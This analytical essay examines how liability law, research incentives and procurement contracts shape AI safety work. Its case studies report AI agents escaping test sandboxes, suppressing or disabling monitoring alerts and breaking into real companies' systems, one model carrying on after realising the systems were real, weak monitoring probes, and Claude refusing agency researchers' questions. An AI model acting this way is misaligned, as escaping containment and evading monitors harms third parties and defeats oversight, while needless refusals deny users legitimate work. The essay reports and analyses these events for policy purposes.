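The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently broke its duties under the Act, gave incorrect or misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored a measure the Commission requested. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

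Those conditions largely fit the claim that the law punishes conduct more than failure. If a monitor gets worse in a way that competent tests could not have revealed, the provider has a good defence. If the provider had evidence of the decline and did not reassess the risk, it could be negligent. If it also gave the AI Office the old figures, it would have supplied misleading information.

The Commission does not appear to have imposed any such fine yet, but it has had the power to do so only since 2 August 2026. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, it fined the social network X almost two years after opening proceedings. The first decisions under Article 101 will probably come long after developers have replaced the models concerned, so for now the fines matter mainly as a threat.

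### Reasonable care and unproven precautions

In an ordinary negligence claim, an injured person has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

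B < P × L

For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the reduction in probability. Suppose a monitor costs $2 million. If it works, it lowers the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%, which saves $4 million on average, so leaving it out would be careless. If the monitor is unproven and has a 30% chance of working, the expected saving is only $1.2 million, and a developer could reasonably do without it. The formula would require the monitor only if its chance of working exceeded 50%.

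Courts rarely have such figures, and juries usually decide by asking what a reasonable person would have done. But the example shows why a developer faces little legal risk for rejecting a method that nobody has shown to work. Relying on that method is riskier, especially if it replaces a cheap, well-tested precaution, such as cutting off a training system's internet access.

Following common practice helps a defendant, who can still lose. In 1932 Hand's court held a tug company liable for the loss of two barges in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that could have received weather warnings. The court rejected the company's defense that most other tug companies did not supply radios either. A court might similarly reject an AI developer's argument that every laboratory uses the same weak monitor.

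Published failures can therefore raise the standard for everyone. Kramár and colleagues showed that averaging probes can miss nearly all attacks in very long prompts. A developer that later relied on such a probe for those prompts would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

States can also combine negligence with other claims. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and unfair trade practices (PPC Land, 2026). Florida could win on negligence without proving that OpenAI misled anyone, or win on misrepresentation without proving negligence. Strict liability does not require carelessness, so the suit could also test whether American courts will punish an AI developer for a failure even if it took reasonable care.

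### When a repair can count as evidence

A developer can improve a safeguard after an accident with little risk that a US federal court will treat the change as an admission that the old one was inadequate. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning by pointing to a later measure that would have made the injury less likely. California has a similar rule for its own courts, though it applies to fewer kinds of claim.

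But Rule 407 has exceptions. If a developer claims that it could not have built a better monitor, the other side can point to the one the developer installed a month later. The rule also excludes only repairs made after the injury in dispute. If a developer repairs one team's monitor in May after a near miss, someone hurt in an accident elsewhere in July can use that repair as evidence that the developer knew about the danger.

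Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule does not cover investigations, because finding out what went wrong does not by itself make anything safer. A court may therefore exclude evidence of the new monitor but admit the report explaining why the old one failed. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the report short, although other developers would learn more from a full one.

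### The new European rules on product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This is the clearest exception to the claim that failure alone goes unpunished, although the directive makes companies compensate victims rather than pay fines.

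A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or the law requires, so the failure of a safety method doesn't automatically make it defective. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one has since appeared, so a developer isn't liable just because someone has developed a better method.

Only individuals can claim, and they can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A company would have to rely on other laws if another company's agents hacked its servers.

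Manufacturers can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. What the manufacturer itself knew is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered the most advanced knowledge that was accessible at the time. The new directive also counts knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example by updating its software. EU countries may exclude the defence for some products.

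The defence would probably not have helped a company whose product relied on an averaging probe. A tester could have found the probe's weakness without any new science, just by trying longer prompts. The defence is better suited to a case where a model learned to conceal its reasoning in a way no available test could reveal.

Because only accessible knowledge counts against the defence, it could also discourage publication. If a laboratory discovers a flaw that affects the whole industry and keeps it secret, other companies can more easily argue that they had no way of knowing about it. The laboratory gains less from secrecy, because a court can order it to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if it refuses.

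### Protecting people who report failures

The European Code of Practice tries to make reporting less frightening. In recital (j) of its safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". They also recognise that evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so they need to keep records beforehand.

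This is much weaker than immunity. The AI Office can still investigate the facts in a report and use them when deciding whether the developer was negligent. The recital also has no force in an American court. California instead protects reports by exempting them from its public records law, as CalMatters notes in its digest of SB 53. The exemption keeps a report from journalists and competitors but doesn't stop the attorney general from suing.

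Since 1976, pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have been able to report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and does not punish anyone. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the penalty if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had not committed another violation in the previous five years.

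A similar scheme might help an engineer who forgot to switch on a monitor. It would not have protected OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident if an attack on another company counted as an accident. The FAA's separate programme for airlines is a closer model for developers. An airline can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and makes a lasting fix.

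A developer's financial incentive to report an incident depends on how likely the incident is to be discovered. Suppose reporting it would cost the developer $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $40 million. A developer that cares only about money will report the incident only if the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. An attack on another company will probably be discovered, because the victim may notice. An agent that escapes its sandbox and damages nothing may have only a 5% chance of being discovered, so the developer would report it only if doing so cost less than $2 million.

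Immunity reduces the legal risk of reporting a failure, and whistleblower protection, which SB 53 provides, makes failures more likely to be discovered. The two work well together because companies gain nothing by volunteering bad news that is unlikely to come out, even if they have immunity. Without immunity, they may respond to a high chance of discovery by keeping fewer records.

Immunity could let a company escape punishment for repeated carelessness by filing its reports on time. The aviation rules address this partly by requiring five years without a violation. An AI developer that runs thousands of agents a day could not meet that standard, so a similar scheme might instead require that the developer had not already reported the same failure.

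### What California made of OpenAI's disclosures

The incidents of 2026 led to inquiries at the FTC, in the US Senate and in Australia, where a hearing covered the online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August that 15 US states wanted answers about Hugging Face. The coalition argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

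California's investigation led to a lawsuit on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. These allegations closely match misstatement, broken commitments and carelessness. The state does not argue that OpenAI is liable merely because a sandbox failed.

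Its public nuisance claim fits less neatly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that California wants the court to weigh the potential harm from unsafe testing against its social value. A court could in principle find the danger too great even if OpenAI had been honest about it. No court has ruled on any of this.

The fixed penalties are small. California seeks $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. A court might count misleading statements separately and reach a much higher figure. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could cost far more than the penalties.

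Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If OpenAI had never studied the problem, the state would not have had that finding to cite.

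Saying little would also have been risky. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and of refusing to provide details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. It also says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can publish detailed reports on one incident while disclosing little about 80 others.

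The figure of 80 also shows how counting incidents can penalise the company that monitors most closely. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 were losses of control that OpenAI had reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Suppose two developers each lose control of agents 100 times, and the one with better monitoring notices 80 cases while the other notices eight. If both report honestly, the first looks ten times as dangerous.

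Regulators could correct for this by asking each developer how many runs it monitored and how thoroughly, as well as how many incidents it found. A developer that expected these questions would have less reason to avoid looking for incidents.

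## How careers and publishing affect the decision to drop a method

California built much of its case against OpenAI on failures that the company had reported itself. Reporting a failure can also hurt an individual researcher, though less severely. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a new monitor and finds that it does no better than a linear probe. She can publish the null result, keep working on the monitor, switch to another method or leave the field. Her contract and job prospects may influence that choice as much as the evidence.

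### Publishing the null result

A researcher might need three months to write up a failed method properly. If ten other groups each have a 30% chance of trying the same idea, and each would lose six months on it, a paper that persuaded them all not to try it would save 18 months of work on average. But the time saved is theirs, and the paper may do little for her next job application.

Machine-learning researchers seem to publish few papers that report negative results. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations from physics, such as those for fluid flow. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both and none mentioned only negative ones. The review covers a single subfield, and McGreivy and Hakim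 call its share of positive results unusually high compared with other sciences.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from outside machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of American social science experiments, which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Many null results are therefore lost before an editor sees them, and a new journal for failures would not solve that problem alone.

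The missing papers also make it harder for the researcher to interpret her result. Suppose 100 teams try methods like hers and 30 beat the baseline. If all 30 successes are published but only seven of the 70 failures are, 81% of the published results are positive. She could reasonably conclude that such methods usually work, that she must have made a mistake, and that she should spend another six months looking for it.

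Sometimes a method appears to fail partly because of a mistake in how it was tested. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a deepfake detector that analysed frequency patterns as well as the images themselves. The design at first appeared to do worse than its baseline, but the gap disappeared when the researchers changed the whole training procedure. With matched training, the frequency analysis still brought no detectable gain. If the researchers had stopped at the first comparison, they would have published a failure caused partly by their own training procedure.

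A credible null result can take more work than a success, because readers will suspect the experiment before they doubt the idea. Lee thinks a sound experiment that finds nothing is almost always worth publishing, but a botched one is worth publishing only if others are likely to repeat the error.

### Workshops, tracks and critiques

Researchers have some places to submit negative results. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) points to a workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, but notes that another outlet has had little activity in recent years. It argues that negative results should become an established part of the field, which a workshop cannot achieve by itself.

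In 2026 NeurIPS made an existing reproducibility challenge one of its official tracks. In its announcement, *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS promises to value a careful failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation. The papers appear in the journal TMLR, not in the NeurIPS proceedings, so they may count for less with an employer who looks for NeurIPS papers. The track is also for testing claims that other people have published, so it doesn't suit the researcher with the failed monitor unless she built it on somebody else's published claim.

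People who refute published claims have reason to expect little credit. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned baseline. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper about the finding, and he documented it only on Twitter. In another case, a peer-reviewed critique of a well-known paper received 2% as many citations as the original.

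Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, because hardly anyone has studied what happens to critiques. The citation comparison is also a little unfair, since a famous paper is cited for many reasons and a critique for only a few. But the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a paper or to retract it against its authors' wishes, so readers find out about problems by chance.

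### Selective reporting in safety research

The closest study of this problem in AI safety, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), scored only eight influential papers on how well they documented their claims. They included the papers that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using written principles. Every paper scored zero for full reporting, which required choosing outcomes in advance and reporting failures and null results as well as successes.

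A zero means that a reader could not find substantive evidence of full reporting, not that anyone hid a failure. Most of these papers come from a field where authors were never asked for full reporting. Navaie chose the eight papers by hand and did most of the scoring, with a second person checking three.

In a separate pilot of ten papers, nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but only one met the standard for complete reporting and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Because the sample was small, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as about 28%. A larger study is under way, with two people scoring at least 30 papers.

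The gap between nine and one is plausible because admitting a limitation is easy. A researcher can write that her monitor "may not generalise" without mentioning that it failed to do so on four datasets, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to continue the work.

### Carrying on with the method

A researcher who keeps working on a method after it fails may find a repair, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probes, or may get a positive result by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. If the method does nothing and each trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% with three trials and 64% with 20. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers also improve methods by adjusting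 them until they work.

A researcher can guard against a misleading result by testing the repaired version of her method on fresh data and tuning the baseline as much as her own method. Lee reports that McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in 79% of the physics papers they studied that claimed to beat standard methods. Careful comparison reduces her chance of a publishable success, which is a problem if her contract ends soon.

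### Who can afford to switch

The same failure costs different people different amounts. The table gives typical terms, with many exceptions.

| | University academic | Independent researcher on a grant | Laboratory employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the job lasts | Often permanent for senior faculty, but tied to a grant for many junior researchers | Usually until the grant runs out | Usually open-ended, though the employer can end it |
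| Pay | Usually below industry rates | What is left after computing and other costs | Usually the highest |
| Freedom to switch | High for faculty, lower for people hired for one project | High day to day, but the next grant may depend on the original plan | Depends on the employer's priorities |
| Who decides whether to publish a failure | Mainly the researchers | Mainly the researcher | Usually the employer |

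Switching methods can be easiest for researchers employed by a company, though they can also find it hardest to publish their reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders without its members losing their jobs, and it published its reasons. Other companies have disclosed less. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises Microsoft for never publishing a report on what caused its Bing chatbot's alarming behaviour in 2023. An employee who knew the cause could not simply have published it herself.

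Independent researchers control their results but may have no salary while they look for the next project. Coordinal Research, a start-up that tried to build a platform for automated safety research, wound down in 2026. Its founder has given a frank account of events, but it leaves out the funders' side.

By that account, the founders spent most of the first half of 2025 building demonstrations and applying for grants, and won none. They then raised $125,000 from an investor. The founder says more than half of a sum that size goes to computing and contractors, and the rest cannot pay two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for more than six months. Even if half were left, two people would each get about $5,200 a month over six months. The founder also describes waiting through six-month grant cycles without contact from funders while spending $5,000 a month of personal savings.

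Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, replaced an early piece of Coordinal's software, and other companies built oversight tools like Coordinal's. In a final push, the founder spent about $30,000 on computing and nearly tripled the system's average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in a month. But a friend could not work out how to use the app, and newer models soon matched or beat the scores. Coefficient Giving later declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience.

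The founder concludes that a small grant can do harm if it keeps a researcher going without paying for the decisive test. If that test costs $30,000 and a funder gives $20,000, the researcher may spend the money on rent and still not know whether the method works. A larger grant might have produced the benchmark results six to ten months sooner, but the founder also admits to being too frugal, attempting too much and showing the work to too few people, problems that more money would not necessarily have fixed.

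### When a grant lapses

The best evidence on what happens to people when research money stops comes from American biomedicine. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked universities' spending records to earnings and tax data to follow individual workers after interruptions of more than 30 days in NIH funding. Like the Howard Hughes study, they compared changes over time, in this case between laboratories whose funding was interrupted and laboratories whose funding continued. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the interruption.

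In laboratories with a single R01 grant, a funding interruption raised the probability of not working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%. About half of the people pushed out of work appeared to leave the country permanently, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued.

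Faculty and laboratories with several grants were largely protected. Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and other staff suffered most. Faculty, who had usually chosen the method, therefore kept their jobs more often than the people who had carried out the work.

These interruptions delayed the research but were not a judgment that it had failed. A laboratory can lose people even when the funder still wants the project. A funder that drops a weak method by letting its grant lapse may similarly harm people it would have liked to keep. It may also lose the null result if the only person who knows why the experiment failed leaves before writing it up.

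The risk in biomedicine has probably grown since the study. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports that the NIH awarded 24% fewer R01 grants in 2025, or 1,319 fewer than expected. AI safety may differ because its researchers can often find well-paid technical work elsewhere. That would limit the harm to them but make it harder for the field to get them back.

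Some people who leave safety research can still help it as grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a grantmaking fellowship, lists two programme officers who used to do technical safety research. Someone who has worked on a method that failed may be quicker to recognise the signs of failure in an application, but may also judge that method too harshly after spending a year on it.

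### Slow methods and fashion

If switching methods were easy, researchers might do it too often. Suppose ten researchers can choose between a popular method with a 30% chance of working and an unpopular one with a 10% chance. If the popular method needs only nine researchers, moving the tenth to the unpopular one raises the chance that at least one method works from 30% to 37%. But that researcher's own chance of working on a successful method falls from 30% to 10%.

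The desire for credit could instead draw researchers to less popular methods. If ten people worked on a popular method with a 30% chance of success and shared the credit equally, each could expect 3% of the credit on average, compared with 10% for someone working alone on an unpopular method with a 10% chance. Whether researchers spread out therefore depends on whether employers reward a distinctive success or a familiar topic. A researcher who needs a job within the year will probably pay more attention to the topics in job advertisements.

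Review panels may add to the pressure. *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes an experiment in which reviewers lowered their scores after seeing a colleague's lower score but did not raise them after seeing a higher one. Such panels will tend to reject ideas that divide opinion. The European Research Council, which exists to fund risky research, was also less likely to fund applicants with a history of novel work, although this did not hold for its senior grants.

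None of this shows that AI safety researchers switch methods too fast. Smith and colleagues suspected the opposite about sparse autoencoders, that too many people had worked on them for too long. Both can happen in one field, because researchers stay with a fashionable method and leave slower ones for it. A series of one-year grants is a poor way to fund work on a theory that needs five years, even if every reviewer is fair.

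### How well the remedies work

Funding researchers for longer would help with both problems, because it would give them the security to drop a bad method or stay with a slow one. The Howard Hughes programme is the best evidence for this, but it also funded researchers generously and selected them carefully, so the long terms may not explain all of its results. A large grant like Resolution's offers similar security, but only to people the funder already trusts.

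Bridge funding, which pays salaries between grants, is a narrower remedy that Tham and colleagues suggest but did not test. If their main estimate carried over, paying 100 people through a two-month gap would cost 200 months of salary and keep about three people in work who would otherwise have left. That is an expensive way to prevent departures, but the money also pays for two months of research by the others, and for time to write up what failed.

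Funders can also change how they choose projects, for example by giving each reviewer a "golden ticket" to pick one proposal regardless of the other reviewers' votes. Stephan and Franzoni report that about half of the proposals that Denmark's Villum Foundation funded this way, and all of those at the Volkswagen Foundation, would not have been funded on their scores alone. But nobody has run a randomised trial to test whether golden tickets lead to better research, and lotteries among middling proposals are almost as untested.

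Registered reports are the remedy for selective reporting with the strongest evidence. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) explains that a journal accepts such a paper based on its question and methods, then publishes it whatever the result. In the psychology study that Lee cites, 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 registered reports. The difference is very large, though suppressed failures are unlikely to explain all of it, because authors choose the format, perhaps more often for ideas they doubt.

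The evidence on registering studies in advance comes from psychology. In machine learning, many experiments are cheap enough that researchers could run them in secret before registering them. Registration would be more convincing for a training run that costs millions, and reviewers could also spot a bad design before anyone paid for the run. A safety funder could do the same without a journal by agreeing on the test and the baseline in advance and paying for the write-up whatever the result.

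There is hardly any evidence that prizes for refutations work. Suppose a researcher needs three months to check a famous result, could earn $37,500 elsewhere in that time, and has a 30% chance of finding a serious error. She would need a prize of $125,000 to break even on average, unless the work also helped her career. Schaeffer and colleagues hope a prestigious conference track would provide that career benefit, and suggest starting with a pilot.

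A prize of that kind would also pay nothing for the 70% of checks in which the original result held up, although a funder would want to know about those too. Navaie's proposal avoids this by using a lottery to choose some important safety claims for independent verification. The checker could then be paid whatever the outcome, and laboratories could not steer the checks towards the claims most likely to hold up. But if only one laboratory accepted such checks, it would bear costs its competitors avoided, so Navaie wants conferences and other institutions to require them of everyone.

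## How buyers and their contracts reward or punish safety methods

Customers could pay more for safety methods that pass outside checks, which would reward laboratories for allowing those checks. But customers can rarely judge for themselves whether a system is safe, so they base their purchases on price, certificates and test scores.

Suppose a working monitor costs $30,000 to build and saves a hospital $100,000 by preventing harm. The hospital can't tell it from a sham that costs almost nothing to build. If 20% of the monitors on sale work, a monitor is worth $20,000 on average, and the hospital won't pay more. An honest seller can't cover its costs at that price and leaves the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of used cars.

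A certificate helps only if sham monitors rarely get one. If 95% of sound monitors and 60% of shams pass the test, about 28% of certified monitors are sound, so a certified monitor is worth about $28,000. Building a sound monitor raises the seller's chance of passing by 35 percentage points, which is worth about $10,000, so the seller does better with a sham. If only 20% of shams pass, a certified monitor is worth about $54,000. The seller's chance of passing then rises by 75 points, which is worth about $41,000, enough to cover the extra cost of building a sound monitor.

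Useful methods can also go unsold. A hospital that buys from a list of certified products has no reason to pay extra for a new, uncertified probe, even if the probe catches attacks that the listed products miss.

Easily counted results have a similar appeal. Anthropic says that some organisations in a pilot of its cybersecurity model reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities in four months. Buyers who want safer software also need to know how severe the vulnerabilities were and how many had been fixed, but the company did not publish either, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out.

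### Schools and Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv sold American schools scanners that it said used AI to pick out weapons while ignoring harmless objects. A school can easily check how quickly students get through a scanner, but it may not learn that the scanner misses weapons until someone brings one in. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student. According to the FTC, officials raised the scanner's sensitivity after the attack, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

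Independent tests had already produced better evidence. The BBC reported in 2022 that the scanner had missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, a result that did not appear in the public version of the testers' report. Schools that relied on the public version had done some checking, but they did not have the miss rate for large knives, which was the figure they most needed.

The FTC accused Evolv of making false claims and settled with the company in November 2024. The order bars Evolv from making unsupported claims and required it to let some schools cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years. Evolv said the case concerned its past marketing, not whether its system worked.

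These schools got the right to cancel only because a regulator stepped in. They could have asked for it at the start, for example through a clause letting them cancel if the scanner missed more than an agreed share of test weapons. A small school district may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause, or the staff to run the test.

### When developers buy tests

AI developers have far more expertise than a school district, but they also buy tests without seeing everything that matters. Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests models' hacking abilities for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In 2026, during tests that were supposed to be isolated simulations, models from all four companies got onto the internet and entered real organisations' systems. The companies' explanations appear in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), *One vendor, four AI labs,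 one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

| Developer | Date of disclosure | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A configuration problem left a path to the internet, and nothing suggested that the models had goals of their own |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A misunderstanding with Irregular left the test systems connected |
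| Meta | 5 August | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" gave the model internet access by accident |
| Google | 18 September | The model stopped once it realised the systems were real, so this was not misalignment |

Irregular said that all four companies' cases involved the same issue and that it had notified the companies in late July. It denied that there had been any sandbox escape in Meta's case. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular also said it had fixed all known problems on its side. It was preparing a paper on how to run such tests securely.

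Constantin argues that one badly configured test environment is a supplier-management problem, whereas four laboratories independently losing control of their models would reveal something about what the models can do. That is largely right about the missing containment. But Irregular's error doesn't explain why the models did not all behave alike once they were outside the test environment. Google says Gemini stopped, while ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Claude carried on after realising it was accessing real companies.

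The developers had paid for results on hacking ability, and those results did not show whether the test network was sealed. Google's incidents happened in May, but it learned of them only when Irregular told it in late July. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. Any buyer whose contract gives it the full records can do the same kind of review, and could do it monthly instead of waiting for a warning.

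Sharing a supplier also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose each contractor has an independent 5% chance of leaving a test network open. If four developers use four different contractors, the chance that all four are affected is less than one in 100,000. If they share one contractor, it is 5%. The expected number of affected developers is 0.2 either way, and a shared contractor can fix the fault for everyone at once. But regulators and customers who compare the four companies' results would be relying on the same contractor's competence for all of them.

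None of the developers appears to have ended its contract with Irregular. Google said it had worked with the firm on changes to its testing. Keeping the firm is defensible, because a contractor that has found and repaired a fault may now be safer than a replacement, and dropping it for reporting the fault would discourage others from reporting faults. But it also means that Irregular faced no visible penalty for its mistake beyond the damage to its reputation.

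Google did not think its incidents warranted public disclosure, because they had not harmed the companies involved. Not disclosing them kept useful information from other buyers of Irregular's tests, who were deciding whether to trust Irregular.

Anthropic reacted more strongly. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI's pauses that summer followed its own incidents. A halt prevents further accidents of this kind but delays results that would show how dangerous a new model is. A developer therefore has good reason to restart quickly, but should first have someone other than the contractor check that the test network is closed.

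### What American agencies ask of vendors

Under memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, US federal agencies should test AI products before buying them where practicable and keep the right to monitor them afterwards. Vendors may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without its explicit consent, and contracts must make it practical to change suppliers. These terms suit unproven methods because an agency can try a product under its own conditions and switch suppliers if it performs poorly.

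Memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, covers large language models and relies more on paperwork. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. These requirements are meant to enforce two principles from an executive order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under that order, a vendor must pay for removing its product if its contract ends because it broke the principles and did not fix the problem.

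An official can confirm in minutes that these documents exist, but neither memorandum sets a minimum performance standard for monitors or jailbreak filters. A vendor with an excellent monitor or filter therefore gets little credit for it unless the agency decides to test it.

### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits

M-26-04 requires vendors to show their usage policies, but a buyer may see a restriction in those policies as a defect. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The two later fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

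In February, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because it threatens fundamental liberties, whether or not the technology works. He also said that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Anthropic's models.

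The Pentagon feared that a restricted model might refuse to work in the middle of an operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence included Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic saying that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

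Both sides based part of their arguments on the fact that nobody can fully predict what the model will do. Anthropic concluded that the military should not give the model a weapon, and the Pentagon concluded that it should not depend on a model with extra limits. At a hearing in May, one judge called the model a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Measuring how often the model refused realistic military tasks would have helped show how serious the Pentagon's concern was, but no test could have settled the disagreement about surveillance.

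In March 2026 the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The lost contract was small for Anthropic. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service briefing by Harris and Cho, put the company's annualised revenue at $14 billion in February, so even the full $200 million in one year would have been about 1.4% of it. The larger threat came from other customers who feared losing military work, and Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. But Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after the dispute reached a crisis. Some of those users may have been rewarding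 Anthropic for the limits, and others may only have heard of Claude through the news.

The courts have disagreed, partly because the Pentagon made its two designations under different statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It held that the statute behind that designation did not require bad intent, so a reasonable fear that Claude would be unreliable was enough.

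Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided two days later, but Morse expected it to grant the rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

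Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The incentive is real, but OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon suggest that it is limited. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that those contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The Pentagon therefore accepts some restrictions, and its dispute with Anthropic may have been as much about who decides when they apply as about the restrictions themselves.

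### Paying testers whatever they find

A tester who is paid only for favorable results has little reason to look for faults, and California's SB 813 forbids payment that depends on an audit's result. But even with a fixed fee, a tester has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses its tester every year. Suppose a tester earns $2 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report lowers its chance of being rehired from 90% to 60%. The report then costs the tester $600,000 in expected fees the next year alone.

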